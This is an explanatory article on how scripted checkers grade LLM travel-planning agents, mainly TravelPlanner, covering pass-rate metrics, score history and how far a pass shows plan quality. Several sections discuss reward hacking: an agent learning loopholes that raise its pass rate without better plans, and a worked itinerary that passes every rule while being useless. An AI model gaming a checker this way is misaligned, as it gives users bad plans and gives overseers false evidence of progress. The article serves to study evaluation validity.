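# Scripted rule checkers as graders of LLM agents: what a passing score shows about the quality of a plan

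## What a scripted checker is and how it grades a plan

An LLM agent is a large language model (LLM) that works through a task in several steps, usually with tools such as a search engine, a database or a code interpreter. In a common design, the ReAct loop, the model writes brief reasoning, calls a tool, reads the output, and repeats this until it returns a result. The result is often a plan, a set of choices that have to fit together. In a travel itinerary, for example, the hotel depends on the city, the city depends on the available flights, and every choice depends on the budget.

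People or a second language model (an LLM judge) can grade an agent's plan, but much research on agents uses a scripted checker, a program that grades an agent's output by fixed rules, without human or model judgement. Papers often call this program a "verifier". A constraint is a requirement that the program can test, such as a spending limit, and the pass rate is the share of outputs that satisfy every rule the checker applies. A good plan meets the user's needs, including those that no rule states. Researchers routinely treat pass rates as evidence about planning ability, and how far that is justified depends on what the checker does with a plan.

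### The main forms of checker

A scripted checker tests a finished plan against each requirement. Any plan that meets them all passes, so the person writing the checker does not need to know the best plan in advance.

Other checkers grade the changes an agent has made. For example, a customer-service agent might have to move a passenger to a later flight by editing an airline's database. When the conversation ends, the checker compares the database with the state a correct run would have left. It does not check the steps the agent took.

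For code, the usual checker is a set of unit tests, small programs that run the agent's code on particular inputs and compare the results with the expected ones. The agent passes if its code passes the tests.

The simplest scripted checkers use string matching, comparing the agent's answer with a reference answer character by character or field by field. NATURAL PLAN, a benchmark of trip, meeting and calendar planning, scores by exact match, according to *TREK* (2026), which presents a newer travel benchmark with a fully deterministic evaluator. Exact match suits tasks with a single right answer, but it would fail a workable itinerary that visited two cities in the opposite order from the reference.

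### TravelPlanner: the requests and the database

*TravelPlanner* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) introduced what has become the standard constraint script for agents. Its benchmark has 1,225 requests for trips within the United States, split into 45 for training, 180 for validation and 1,000 for testing. Trips last three, five or seven days and cover one, two or three cities. An easy request is usually for one traveller with a budget, such as three days from Washington to Myrtle Beach in March 2022 for at most $1,400. A medium request is for two to eight people and adds one requirement about food or lodging. A hard request adds three requirements and may also rule out a means of transport.

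The agent gathers its facts through six search tools, which query a closed database of nearly four million records, almost all of them flights. The database never changes, so every agent searches the same data. Xie and colleagues took real flights from March 2022 but set each price by multiplying the distance by a random factor between 0.2 and 0.5. They also assigned restaurants to cities and house rules to rooms at random. A program can verify a price or a minimum stay only if it can look the fact up. The invented details don't hinder the checker, because the database contains every fact it needs.

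Twenty graduate students wrote the reference plans, one for each request, taking about 12 minutes per plan. Xie and colleagues accepted a plan only if it met every constraint in the evaluation script. They then reset each budget based on what the human plan cost, because the original budgets might have been too generous. Every request therefore has at least one passing answer. The human score of 100% that later papers compare with models' scores comes from this selection process, not from testing people.

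### From prose to verdict

Agents write their itineraries in ordinary language, which a rule-based program cannot reliably read, so a language model first converts them into structured data. In the original set-up, GPT-4-Turbo writes one entry per day, with fixed fields for the current city, transport, breakfast, lunch, dinner, attractions and accommodation. It replaces vague phrases such as "eat at home" with a dash. The script then applies its rules to this record, so it does not grade anything in the itinerary that has no field.

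Eight of the thirteen rules are "commonsense" constraints, which apply to every trip even though the user never mentions them. The other five are "hard" constraints, which apply when the request calls for them.

| Constraint | What the plan must satisfy |
|---|---|
| *Commonsense* | |
| Within sandbox | Everything in the plan exists in the database; anything else counts as a hallucination |
| Complete information | Nothing essential is missing, such as lodging for a night |
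| Within current city | Each day's activities lie in that day's city or cities |
| Reasonable city route | The changes of city make sense |
| Diverse restaurants | No restaurant appears twice |
| Diverse attractions | No attraction appears twice |
| Non-conflicting transportation | The trip does not combine clashing modes, such as self-driving and a flight |
| Minimum nights stay | The stay is at least as long as the lodging requires |
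| *Hard* | |
| Budget | The total cost stays within the user's limit |
| Room rule | The lodging allows what the user needs: parties, smoking, children under ten, pets or visitors |
| Room type | The lodging is an entire room, a private room, a shared room or anything but a shared room, as the user asked |
| Cuisine | The meals match the user's choice among seven cuisines, from Chinese to French |
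| Transportation | The plan avoids flights, or self-driving, if the user ruled them out |

Xie and colleagues also describe "environment" constraints, such as the absence of any flight between two cities. The checker doesn't score these separately, but an agent that ignores them tends to invent a flight or leave a gap in the plan, which breaks one of the first two rules.

Xie and colleagues reproduce examples of plans that break the rules. One itinerary uses the same restaurant for lunch on the first day and breakfast on the second. Another books a family with young children for two nights at a property that bans children under ten and requires a stay of at least three nights. In a third case, the user had set a budget of $3,000. The agent calculated that its plan cost $3,216, tried cheaper meals, and then reasoned that a small overrun might be acceptable. A human client might have agreed,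 but the plan fails because the budget rule allows no overrun.

The list also has gaps. *CRAFT* (2026), for example, points out that a system can score perfectly on benchmarks of this kind without producing a route.

### Micro, macro and final pass rates

Thirteen verdicts per plan need some kind of summary, and the choice of summary matters a good deal. Let $P$ be the set of plans under test and $C_p$ the set of constraints that apply to plan $p$. The symbol $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 when the statement inside it is true and 0 otherwise. The micro pass rate counts constraints:

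$$\text{micro} = \frac{\sum_{p \in P} \sum_{c \in C_p} \mathbb{1}[p \text{ meets } c]}{\sum_{p \in P} |C_p|}$$

The macro pass rate counts plans, and gives credit only for a clean sheet:

$$\text{macro} = \frac{\sum_{p \in P} \mathbb{1}[p \text{ meets every } c \in C_p]}{|P|}$$

TravelPlanner reports both rates twice, once for the commonsense constraints and once for the hard ones. The final pass rate, which is the headline figure, requires a plan to satisfy both groups at once:

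$$\text{final} = \frac{\sum_{p \in P} \mathbb{1}[p \text{ meets all its commonsense and all its hard constraints}]}{|P|}$$

An agent that delivers no plan within 30 steps fails that request.

Suppose a checker tests ten plans against ten constraints each, and each plan breaks exactly one. Together the plans meet 90 of the 100 constraints, so the micro rate is 90%. No plan meets all ten, so the macro rate is 0%. If one plan instead breaks all ten of its constraints and the other nine break none, both rates are 90%. With ten constraints per plan and a micro rate of 90%, the macro rate can be anywhere from 0% to 90%, depending on how the errors are spread across the plans.

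Real results look more like the first case. When Xie and colleagues gave GPT-4-Turbo all the necessary information, it met 80.6% of the commonsense constraints on the test set, but it met all eight on only 15.2% of requests, and its final pass rate was 4.4%. Better systems narrow the gap but don't close it. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents* (Wu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports a model that meets 96.9% of commonsense constraints and 78.7% of hard constraints, while 62.8% of its plans pass. The all-or-nothing count is harsh but easy to defend for a trip, because a plan that leaves the traveller without a bed on the third night is little use even if it meets the twelve other rules.

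### Why researchers grade with scripts

The first reason to grade with a script is the number of plans. In their standard training run, Wu and colleagues went through 1,000 requests five times and had the model attempt each request eight times on each pass, which produced 40,000 itineraries to grade. A person who spent one minute on each would need more than 650 hours, and Wu and colleagues ran many such experiments. They chose TravelPlanner partly because its tools run on a local database, which allows many queries in parallel at no cost per query.

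A script also returns the same verdict every time it checks the same structured plan, so two laboratories can compare results without worrying that the grader was inconsistent. *TREK* criticizes a rival simulation-based evaluator because its scores are not reproducible bit for bit. Nimasha, Wijerathne and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-based Personalized Travel Planner*, praise deterministic evaluation as reproducible and auditable. The design of an LLM judge guarantees neither property. In TravelPlanner, the guarantee applies only after the extraction step, in which a language model converts the prose plan to data. If that model omits a hotel, the script will fail a plan that included one.

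Anyone can read the rules and object to a specific one. Xie and colleagues released their scripts and conceded that their criteria rest on their own consensus and that other people may define common sense differently. For example, a reader who sees nothing wrong with eating twice at a favourite restaurant can find the rule that forbids it and dispute it.

Because the script tests constraints one at a time, it can also report which ones a plan broke, and researchers use these reports to diagnose an agent's weaknesses. With all information supplied, GPT-4-Turbo never repeated an attraction on the test set, but it met minimum-stay rules on only 29% to 37% of requests, depending on difficulty, and stayed within budget on 25% to 37%. Neither of these last two rules can be checked by looking at a single day of the plan. The reports can also go back to the agent as a list of things to fix.

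A numerical verdict can also serve as a reward in reinforcement learning, where a model makes many attempts and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Xie and colleagues encouraged this use of their script from the start, but forbade cheating on the validation and test sets. The reward can be the final verdict alone, which is 0 or 1, or it can add partial credit from the micro and macro scores. Wu and colleagues tried both.

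### Score history: from 0.6% to 97%

In the first results, from 2024, GPT-4-Turbo passed 0.6% of the test requests when using the tools, and the other four models passed none. The agents failed partly because they repeated invalid searches, gave up early and then made up flight numbers. But supplying all the facts, a setting that the literature calls "sole-planning", raised GPT-4-Turbo's pass rate only to 4.4%. A conventional program that always chose the cheapest option scored 0%. Choosing the cheapest restaurant for every meal would be enough to break the rule against repeating restaurants.

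Gundawar, Verma and colleagues (2024) added an external critic loop in *Robust Planning with LLM-Modulo Framework*. The model drafts a plan, and small programs called critics check it. Each critic either accepts the plan or rejects it with a message describing the fault. A controller adds these messages to the original prompt and prompts the model for a new draft, until every critic accepts the plan or ten rounds have passed. On the 180 validation requests, with the facts supplied, this raised GPT-4-Turbo's score from 4.4% to 20.6%. The older GPT-3.5-Turbo rose from 0% to 5.0% with all the critics, and reached no more than 2.8% with any single group of them.

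The critics in this loop were TravelPlanner's own constraints, so the model got up to ten rounds of feedback from the rules used to grade its final plan. That is a sensible way to build a travel planner, but the 20.6%, unlike the 4.4%, measures how well a model repairs a plan after being told what is wrong with it.

In *Large Language Models Can Solve Real-World Planning Rigorously with Formal Verification Tools*, Hao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) had the language model translate the request for a solver called Z3 instead of planning the trip itself. The model turned the request into a list of steps in English, then turned each step into code that fetched data and stated the constraints. Z3 is a satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solver, which takes a set of variables and a set of logical and arithmetical conditions and searches for values that make all the conditions true. For a three-day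 trip to one city, for example, the code creates a date variable for each of the two journeys and requires the first to fall on day 0 and the second on day 2.

The system passed 93.9% of the test requests with Claude 3 Opus as the translator and 90.2% with GPT-4. The GPT-4 figure rose to 97.0% when an added step sorted the request into fixed fields before translation. o1-preview, which Hao and colleagues describe as the strongest reasoning model of the time, passed 10.0% of the validation requests on its own with all the facts supplied. They cite 65% for the same model inside the critic loop.

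The jump is so large because the solver is guaranteed to produce a passing plan if the code states the checker's rules correctly and the solver has enough time. An SMT solver of this kind is sound, which means that any plan it returns satisfies all the conditions it received. It is also complete, which means that it will eventually find a satisfying plan if one exists. In TravelPlanner one always exists, because the students wrote a satisfying plan for every request. Hao and colleagues capped the solver at 30 minutes per request, and only 1.3% of requests reached the cap. On the validation set, a solved request took 38 seconds on average.

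The solver can revise any choice in light of any other, which a language model writing an itinerary day by day cannot do in the same way. The model has already chosen the flights and the hotel by the time the total turns out to exceed the budget.

Much of the credit also belongs to the people who wrote the prompts. Hao and colleagues expressed the constraints for three sample requests by hand, gave the model these worked examples, and tuned the prompts on the rest of the training set. The 0.6% and 97.0% results both used GPT-4 models, so the gain came from putting the rules into a form that a machine could search rather than from any great advance in the language model. A high final pass rate on a benchmark with public rules can therefore reflect careful encoding of those rules as much as ability to plan.

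### Scores and settings in 2025 and 2026

Later work has mostly gone back to agents that plan without a formal solver. *ATLAS* (2025), a system of several cooperating agents, reached 44.44% on the validation set. *Planner-R1* (2025) trained a model with 32 billion parameters by reinforcement learning and reached 56.9% on the test set with tools. That was 2.7 times GPT-5's score, so GPT-5 scored about 21%.

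Wu and colleagues then got a higher pass rate from a much smaller model, a version of Qwen2.5 with 7 billion parameters. It passed 0.1% of the test requests before any special training, 19.7% after learning to imitate a stronger model's successful runs, and then 62.8% after reinforcement learning with the checker's scores as the reward. Kimi-K2.5, a far larger general-purpose model without this training, passed 11.8%. GPT-5 and Kimi-K2.5 are not among the strongest models of late 2026, so their scores don't show what current models can do unaided.

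*Decoupled Travel Planning with Behavior Forest* (Yuan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports the highest recent score. Its system splits the trip into transport, lodging, meals and attractions, and a language model searches for options in each part under that part's constraints. A coordinating step then checks the combination against shared limits such as the budget, and sends the parts back for revision if it fails. On the validation set, the system passed 91.67% of requests when it had to gather the facts with tools and 94.44% when it was given them.

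Yuan and colleagues present the first of these figures as a lead of 6.67 percentage points over the best earlier method, the solver system of Hao and colleagues, which scored 85.0% in their own re-run. Hao and colleagues published 93.3% on the same 180 requests, and up to 98.9% with the additional sorting step, so their 2024 solver is still ahead on the published figures. It is unclear why the re-run scored so much lower. The choice of language model is one possible reason, since the solver system's score fell to 66.7% when Mistral-Large did the translating.

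## What a pass can and cannot establish

A pass from a scripted checker establishes that the agent's output satisfied every rule in the program. For a TravelPlanner itinerary, this rules out errors such as invented hotels, nights without accommodation and costs above the budget. A plan that passes can still be poor, because the rules are not the same as the user's needs. Outcome validity, which means that a pass indicates the task was done, depends on how closely the rules match those needs.

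### Where rules and needs come apart

Coverage is the extent to which the rules test what makes an output good. If no rule tests for a need, the checker can pass a bad plan, which is a false accept. The opposite error, a false reject, occurs when the checker fails a good plan. TravelPlanner's ban on repeating a restaurant can cause this.

A rule can also cover less than its name suggests. *Do Not Waste Your Rollouts* (2026), a paper on reusing lessons from earlier attempts, spells out the TravelPlanner script's logic for its planner. According to that description, one Mexican meal in the whole trip satisfies a request for Mexican food. To enforce the rule against driving, the script searches the transport field for "Self-driving" with a capital S, but the instructions on the *TravelPlanner Leaderboard* page specify lower case. A plan that follows those instructions can therefore use driving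 for the whole trip and still pass this rule.

A request is an imperfect record of what the user needs. *How Constraints and Preferences Shape Travel Planning* (2026) reports that travellers sometimes started with incomplete knowledge of a destination or unrealistic expectations. Human travel agents questioned infeasible requests and proposed alternatives, but AI tools rarely did, and travellers often discovered the problem only after they had a plan. A checker that tests a plan against the stated request inherits any mistake in the request. This problem doesn't arise in TravelPlanner because Xie and colleagues had GPT-4 write the requests from randomly chosen elements and made sure that each had a passing plan. An agent can't earn credit there by questioning the request.

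### An itinerary that passes and is useless

Suppose a couple in Charlotte, North Carolina, want to spend three days in Ithaca, New York, with their six-year-old on a budget of $1,700. They want a whole apartment that accepts children under ten, would like some Mexican food, and don't want to drive. An agent returns the plan below. Both flights are TravelPlanner entries and appear in a sample plan in *Do Not Waste Your Rollouts* for a trip in the opposite direction. The letters stand in for Ithaca listings in the database.

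| | Day 1 | Day 2 | Day 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current city | from Charlotte to Ithaca | Ithaca | from Ithaca to Charlotte |
| Transport | Flight F3786167, 21:42 to 23:26 | - | Flight F3633413, 05:38 to 07:46 |
| Breakfast | Restaurant A (Mexican) | Restaurant D | Restaurant G |
| Attraction | Museum A | Park B | Museum C |
| Lunch | Restaurant B | Restaurant E | Restaurant H |
| Dinner | Restaurant C | Restaurant F | Restaurant I |
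| Lodging | Apartment K | Apartment K | - |

The family lands shortly before midnight on the first day and takes off before six in the morning on the third, so they get one day in Ithaca. Six of the nine meals and two of the three attractions are scheduled for times when they are still in Charlotte, on their way to the airport or already home. The only Mexican meal is a breakfast in Ithaca, scheduled about fifteen hours before they arrive.

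The plan still satisfies all eight commonsense rules. The script lists the cities in order (Charlotte, Ithaca, Ithaca, Ithaca, Charlotte). It requires the trip to start and end at home and every city in between to appear at least twice in a row. No restaurant or attraction appears twice. The apartment appears on two consecutive days, which is enough if its minimum stay is two nights or less. Day 1 has transport, and the trip uses only one mode. Each entry belongs to a city listed for its day. The script matches a flight to the database by number, origin and destination, not by hour or date. Nothing essential is missing, because the format prescribes a dash for transport on a day without travel between cities, and the last day needs no lodging.

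The plan also satisfies the hard rules. If each flight costs $150 a person, each meal $20 a person and the apartment $120 a night for up to three people, the script's formula gives $900 for flights, $540 for meals and $240 for lodging. The total of $1,680 is within budget, although it includes $360 for meals that nobody can eat. The formula omits museum tickets and the ride from the airport. The apartment is the right type and accepts young children, nobody drives, and Restaurant A meets the request for Mexican food.

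An agent can write a plan like this without intending to deceive. *Do Not Waste Your Rollouts* gives its planner a critical rule that the return day must include breakfast, lunch, dinner and an attraction in the last destination city. That may be stricter than the script, since the leaderboard's format allows a dash for an unplanned meal. But a planner that follows the rule and picks the 05:38 flight will schedule dinner in a city the family left that morning.

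Later benchmarks have addressed this gap. *TripScore* (2025) gives a language-model reviewer criteria that rule out activities during transport, visits outside opening hours, and anything scheduled before a departure that is earlier than 10 a.m. TravelPlanner could easily add a rule about flight times, which are in its database, but checking visits against opening hours would require adding a field for visit times to its plan format. The original protocol remains in use, and Nimasha and colleagues adopted it for their own planner.

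TravelPlanner's 1,225 human reference plans cannot reveal these faults, because only plans that passed the script entered the dataset. All of them should pass if the script is run again, whatever is wrong with its rules. If the script rejected a student's sensible plan, the reference set doesn't include it. The set also contains no deliberately bad plans, which one would need to look for false accepts.

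### How coverage limits a claim

The cost of missing rules is easy to underestimate, because each untested need may look nearly safe by itself. Suppose that a pass guarantees every tested need, that five needs have no rule, and that each of the five is met in 90% of passing plans, independently of the others. A passing plan is good only if it meets all five:

$$P(\text{good} \mid \text{pass}) = 0.9^5 \approx 0.59$$

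So 41% of passing plans are bad, even though the checker applied every rule correctly. An agent with a 97% pass rate would deliver good plans on about 57% of requests. With ten untested needs instead of five, only 35% of passing plans would be good. With five, each need would have to be met in about 98% of passing plans for 90% of those plans to be good.

Assuming that the five failures are independent is convenient but probably wrong. A plan with a badly timed flight is likely to have badly timed meals too. Without knowing how often the failures occur together, we can say only that the share of passing plans that are good is between 50%, if they never do, and 90%, if they always do.

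The 90% also depends on the agent, so it can change with a different agent even if the checker stays the same. A language model trained on many real itineraries will often choose a reasonable flight even though no rule requires it. The solver that Hao and colleagues used has no such training, and it does not favor a morning arrival over a midnight one if both plans satisfy its conditions. Two systems with the same pass rate can therefore differ a good deal in how many good plans they produce.

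### False accepts, false rejects and J

Coverage explains where many errors come from. To work out what they do to a score, one needs their rates. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors, describe a checker by two numbers. In the notation used here, the false-accept rate $a$ is the share of bad plans that pass, and the false-reject rate $r$ is the share of good plans that fail. A third number combines them:

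$$J = 1 - a - r$$

This is Youden's index, a standard measure of how well a test separates two groups. A perfect checker has $J = 1$. At $J = 0$, good and bad plans pass equally often, so a pass carries no information about a plan's quality. Below zero, bad plans pass more often than good ones.

Let $g$ be the share of an agent's plans that are good. The passes consist of the good plans that the checker didn't reject and the bad plans that it let through:

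$$\text{pass rate} = g(1-r) + (1-g)a = a + Jg$$

Even an agent with no good plans at all gets a pass rate of $a$, and each additional percentage point of good plans raises the score by $J$ points. Rearranging the equation gives a correction:

$$g = \frac{\text{pass rate} - a}{J}$$

If 300 of 1,000 plans are good, a checker with a false-accept rate $a$ of 20% and a false-reject rate $r$ of 10% passes 270 of the good plans and 140 of the 700 bad ones, 410 in all. Of these 410 plans, 66% are good and 34% are bad. The 34% is easy to confuse with the 20% false-accept rate, which is the share of bad plans that pass. Here $J$ is 0.7, so the correction gives (0.41 − 0.20) / 0.7 = 0.30, the true share of good plans.

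Now let the agent learn a loophole that lifts $a$ to 60%, while its good plans stay as they were.

| | Before the loophole | After the loophole |
|---|---|---|
| Good plans out of 1,000 | 300 | 300 |
| Good plans that pass | 270 | 270 |
| Bad plans that pass | 140 | 420 |
| Total passes | 410 | 690 |
| Share of passes that are good | 66% | 39% |
| Estimate of good plans from the original correction | 30% | 70% |

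The pass rate has risen by 28 points, but the agent is no better at planning. The correction makes the apparent gain even larger because it counts all the new passes as good plans and then divides by 0.7. With the new rates ($a$ = 60%, $J$ = 0.3), it would return 30% again, but finding those rates requires examining the agent's new plans.

An impossible result sometimes reveals the change. With $a$ = 20% and $r$ = 10%, the pass rate has to be between 20% and 90%, apart from chance variation. A score of 97% would imply that 110% of the plans were good, so at least one of the error rates must be wrong. The 69% in the example is well within the range, so it gives no sign of a problem.

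Comparisons between agents depend on the same assumption. If two agents have the same $a$ and $r$, and $J$ is positive, the one with the larger share of good plans also has the higher expected pass rate. But suppose one agent has 30% good plans and a false-accept rate of 20%, while another has 20% good plans and a false-accept rate of 40%, with $r$ at 10% for both. Their expected pass rates are 41% and 50%, so the agent with fewer good plans ranks higher.

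Gupta and Joshi distinguish random errors, which are independent of the request and the response once we know whether the response is correct, from systematic errors, which depend on some property of the response, such as its format or a keyword. An agent can learn to trigger systematic errors. For example, TravelPlanner has no rule about flight times, so every plan with a midnight arrival benefits. Experiments are needed to show whether training leads agents to exploit such gaps, but a single audited value of $a$ is safest to use when the errors are random or the agent has not changed.

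Gupta and Joshi also point out that the intended standard is a choice. A correct answer with flawed reasoning is a true pass if the standard is a correct final answer, but a false accept if the standard is valid reasoning. Likewise, the itinerary for Ithaca is a true pass when measured against the thirteen written rules, but a false accept when measured against what the family needs. A report of $a$ and $r$ means little unless it states which standard the auditor used.

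### Retrying until a plan passes

Many systems let an agent try again until the checker accepts something. This is most tempting on hard tasks, where a single attempt rarely succeeds, and hard tasks are also where it does the most damage. Suppose only 2% of attempts are good, and the checker is a respectable one with $a$ = 5% and $r$ = 10%. Out of every 1,000 attempts, 18 of the 20 good plans pass, and so do 49 of the 980 bad ones:

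$$P(\text{good} \mid \text{pass}) = \frac{0.02 \times 0.90}{0.02 \times 0.90 + 0.98 \times 0.05} = \frac{0.018}{0.067} \approx 0.27$$

Only 27% of the accepted plans are good. More attempts increase the number of requests that end with an accepted plan, but not the share of accepted plans that are good.

| Attempts allowed per request | Requests with an accepted plan | Requests with a good accepted plan |
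|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.7% | 1.8% |
| 10 | 50% | 13% |
| 50 | 97% | 26% |

If a developer reported the middle column for 50 attempts, the task would look nearly solved, even though the system delivers a good plan only about a quarter of the time. On an easier task, where half of the attempts are good, 95% of the plans the same checker accepted would be good. Retrying therefore concentrates wrongly accepted plans among the hardest requests.

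False accepts matter far more than false rejects here. If the checker never rejected a good plan, the share of good plans among those it accepts would rise only from 27% to 29%. Cutting the false-accept rate from 5% to 0.5% would instead raise that share to 79%. Gupta and Joshi report a related theoretical result, that a verifier's behaviour near a false-accept rate of zero limits the accuracy one can reach with it.

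These figures assume independent attempts, but developers often tell the agent what failed, as Gundawar and colleagues did with their critics. *Do Not Waste Your Rollouts* describes a system that uses a language model to turn failed checks into general lessons and adds them to the prompt for the next round. With one Qwen3 model, the system passed 34% of TravelPlanner requests, against 28% for repeated refinement of a single answer. Such feedback can improve a plan on the needs that have rules, but because the lessons come from failed rules, the method produces none about needs that no rule covers.

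### Goodhart's law and hackable proxies

Economists and computer scientists call the general problem Goodhart's law, after a 1975 paper by Charles Goodhart. The usual short version is that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim for it. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) gives the examples of a boat in a racing game that circles to collect bonus items instead of following the track, and of universities that reject their best applicants to look more selective.

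They also supply a formal definition. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, such as a trained agent. Let $V_1(\pi)$ be the average reward that policy $\pi$ earns under the true reward function and $V_2(\pi)$ the average it earns under a proxy, the measure one actually optimizes. The pair of reward functions is hackable if, among the policies under consideration, there are two, $\pi$ and $\pi'$, for which

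$$V_1(\pi) < V_1(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad V_2(\pi) > V_2(\pi')$$

In words, the proxy ranks $\pi$ above $\pi'$, but the true reward ranks $\pi$ below $\pi'$. If no such pair exists, increasing the proxy never decreases the true reward.

Skalse and colleagues illustrate this with a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. If each room is worth 1 and the proxy rewards only the attic and the bedroom, the proxy is unhackable because a higher proxy score never goes with a lower true one, even though the robot may neglect the kitchen. If the proxy rewards only the attic, it is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms, which is worth twice as much. A proxy that rewards every room can also be hackable if its weights are rough. If the rooms are truly worth 1, 1.5 and 2, a proxy that counts each as 1 is unhackable. If the kitchen is worth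 3 instead, the same proxy is hackable, because it scores the attic and bedroom (worth 2.5) above the kitchen alone. In this example, leaving rooms out is harmless as long as they are worth less together than any single room the proxy keeps.

Two plans are enough to show that TravelPlanner's checker fails this test. It passes the Ithaca itinerary and rejects a plan with sensible flights and a total cost of $1,701, which would be far better for the family. The checker wrongly accepts one plan and wrongly rejects the other, but over many requests, false accepts alone can give a worse agent the higher score. If one agent writes good, passing plans for half of all requests and fails on the rest, while another writes a useless passing plan for every request, the second has twice the pass rate despite producing no good plans.

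Skalse and colleagues prove that, over the set of all stochastic policies (those that may choose actions at random), a pair of reward functions is unhackable only when the two rank every policy identically or one of them is constant. A policy's expected reward is a weighted sum of how often it takes each action in each state. Outside those two cases, an agent that can shift those frequencies freely can always find a change that raises one weighted sum and lowers the other. For any finite set of policies, however, non-trivial unhackable pairs exist.

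This conclusion is arguably too broad, because the definition requires only that a bad trade exist somewhere, and training may never reach it. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definitions are conservative and suggest looking for proxies that are safe approximately, or under limited optimization. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) calls the condition "clearly too restrictive" and offers another. As *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) restates it, the proxy must first correlate with the true reward under some reference policy, such as the agent before training. It is then hackable only if the policy that maximizes the proxy earns less true reward than the reference policy.

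The weaker definition suits a developer who wants to know whether training will do harm, but it is less useful for interpreting a score. In the example with the loophole, the agent produced 300 good plans both before and after training, so by this definition no harm occurred. But its pass rate rose from 41% to 69%, and a reader would have been wrong to take that as progress.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2020), whom Skalse and colleagues also cite, showed that optimizing a proxy can drive the true reward arbitrarily low when the proxy depends on only some of the features that matter, as a checker with missing rules does. Their proof assumes that each feature brings diminishing returns and that improving one requires giving up more and more of the others. Travel budgets often work this way, since a dollar or hour spent satisfying a rule can't be spent on something the rules omit.

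### When the rules are the whole goal

A pass is still valuable when the rules define the task completely, as they do in classical planning, a branch of AI that long predates language models. A classical planning problem consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a starting state and a set of goal states. Each action is possible only in certain states, and taking it in one of them always leads to the same next state. A plan is valid if every action is possible when its turn comes and the last state is a goal state. A program can check both conditions, and the plan has no other requirements to meet.

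*Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (Miró López-Feliu and colleagues, 2026) presents such a test for language models. It has 50 tasks in five domains, each with a hidden model in PDDL, the standard notation for planning problems. The agent gets only a description in English. One domain concerns spreading work across servers, and its description states that a server's current load must be strictly below its capacity before it takes on more. The best configuration solved 78% of the solvable tasks when it wrote out a whole plan in advance, but no configuration exceeded 40% when agents acted step by step. One of the four models was Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, which is far behind the systems of late 2026, so the scores matter less than how to interpret them. A score of 78% here means that 78% of the plans were valid, with no allowance needed for unstated wishes.

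The test also grades things that checkers of final results usually miss. An agent can reach the right end state after an illegal step, and a checker that only compares databases at the end would pass it. In this test, an impossible action immediately ends a step-by-step run. Ten of the tasks have no solution, and an agent earns credit for saying so, which TravelPlanner doesn't allow. Agents recognized that these tasks were unsolvable in under 10% of episodes. The test also defines the quality of a valid plan exactly, as the length of the shortest possible plan divided by the length of the agent's plan.

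This certainty requires giving up some realism, as Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues acknowledge, and one weak point remains, because the formal statement has to describe the problem people have in mind. GPT-5 wrote the English descriptions from the PDDL files, and the researchers checked them by hand against those files. If a description had omitted the capacity requirement, an agent could have failed for breaking a rule it was never told.

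Mathematical proof carries the same risk. Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check, can verify that a proof proves the formal statement it is given, but not that the statement expresses the intended problem. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit of five formal-proof benchmarks that found vacuous statements, which inflate scores, and unprovable ones, which deflate them. They also describe a system that translates ordinary answers into formal statements before trying to prove them. Its precision is 84.5%, so about 15% of the answers it accepts are wrong.

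## Travel plans that pass, judged by experts and users

Travel checkers can't judge a plan with the certainty possible in classical planning, because nobody can write down everything that makes a trip good. Someone has to judge passing itineraries by a standard other than the rules to learn how many are good. Since 2025, researchers have compared passing plans with itineraries from travel agencies, asked professional planners to choose between them, and counted how often users accepted them.

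### Passing plans beside real itineraries

In *TripTailor*, Shen, Wang and colleagues (2025) started from the 97% score of Hao and colleagues' solver and asked whether plans made that way could compete with plans people design. They collected highly rated self-guided itineraries for 40 Chinese cities from online travel agencies, then added transport and any missing restaurants. A language model wrote a request to suit each itinerary. The result was nearly 4,000 requests, 703 of them for testing, each paired with a largely real plan for comparison.

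| Measure | What a plan needs | Grader |
|---|---|---|
| Feasibility | Everything in the plan exists in the database, and nothing essential is missing | Script |
| Rationality | No restaurant or attraction appears twice, meal prices fall in the requested range, visits last about as long as recommended, and the total is within budget | Script |
| Personalization | The plan suits the request better than the real itinerary does | Language models |

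The researchers use two kinds of model to judge personalization. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 each rate the agent's plan and the real itinerary from 1 to 5, and the researchers average the results after swapping the order of the plans. Separately, a small reward model predicts which itinerary fits the request better. It was trained on pairs that each contained the real itinerary for a request and one for a similar request with the same cities and length. The headline figure counts the plans that satisfy every scripted rule and beat the real itinerary according to either kind of model.

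| System | Feasible | Rational | Both | Both, and beat the real itinerary | Share of passing plans that beat it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 96.6% | 22.6% | 21.5% | 7.5% | 35% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 93.3% | 15.1% | 14.4% | 7.8% | 54% |
| o1-mini | 78.0% | 20.5% | 18.3% | 9.4% | 51% |
| GPT-4o mini with a fixed workflow | 97.3% | 63.7% | 63.3% | 16.2% | 26% |

The last column is the fifth divided by the fourth. GPT-4o passed the rules about 1.5 times as often as DeepSeek-V3, but produced almost the same number of winning plans. The workflow in the bottom row has a weaker model choose transport, rank attractions, write a draft, and then add nearby restaurants and a hotel, in that order. Its pass rate was three times GPT-4o's, but it produced only twice as many winning plans.

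The pass rate does not take into account the distance between stops. Shen and colleagues measured this distance but set no limit on it, because there was no standard answer to check against. In the plans of GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and o1-mini, consecutive stops were about 17 to 18 kilometres apart in a straight line, compared with 7.3 kilometres in the real itineraries. A plan can therefore pass even if the traveller would have to go back and forth across a city all day.

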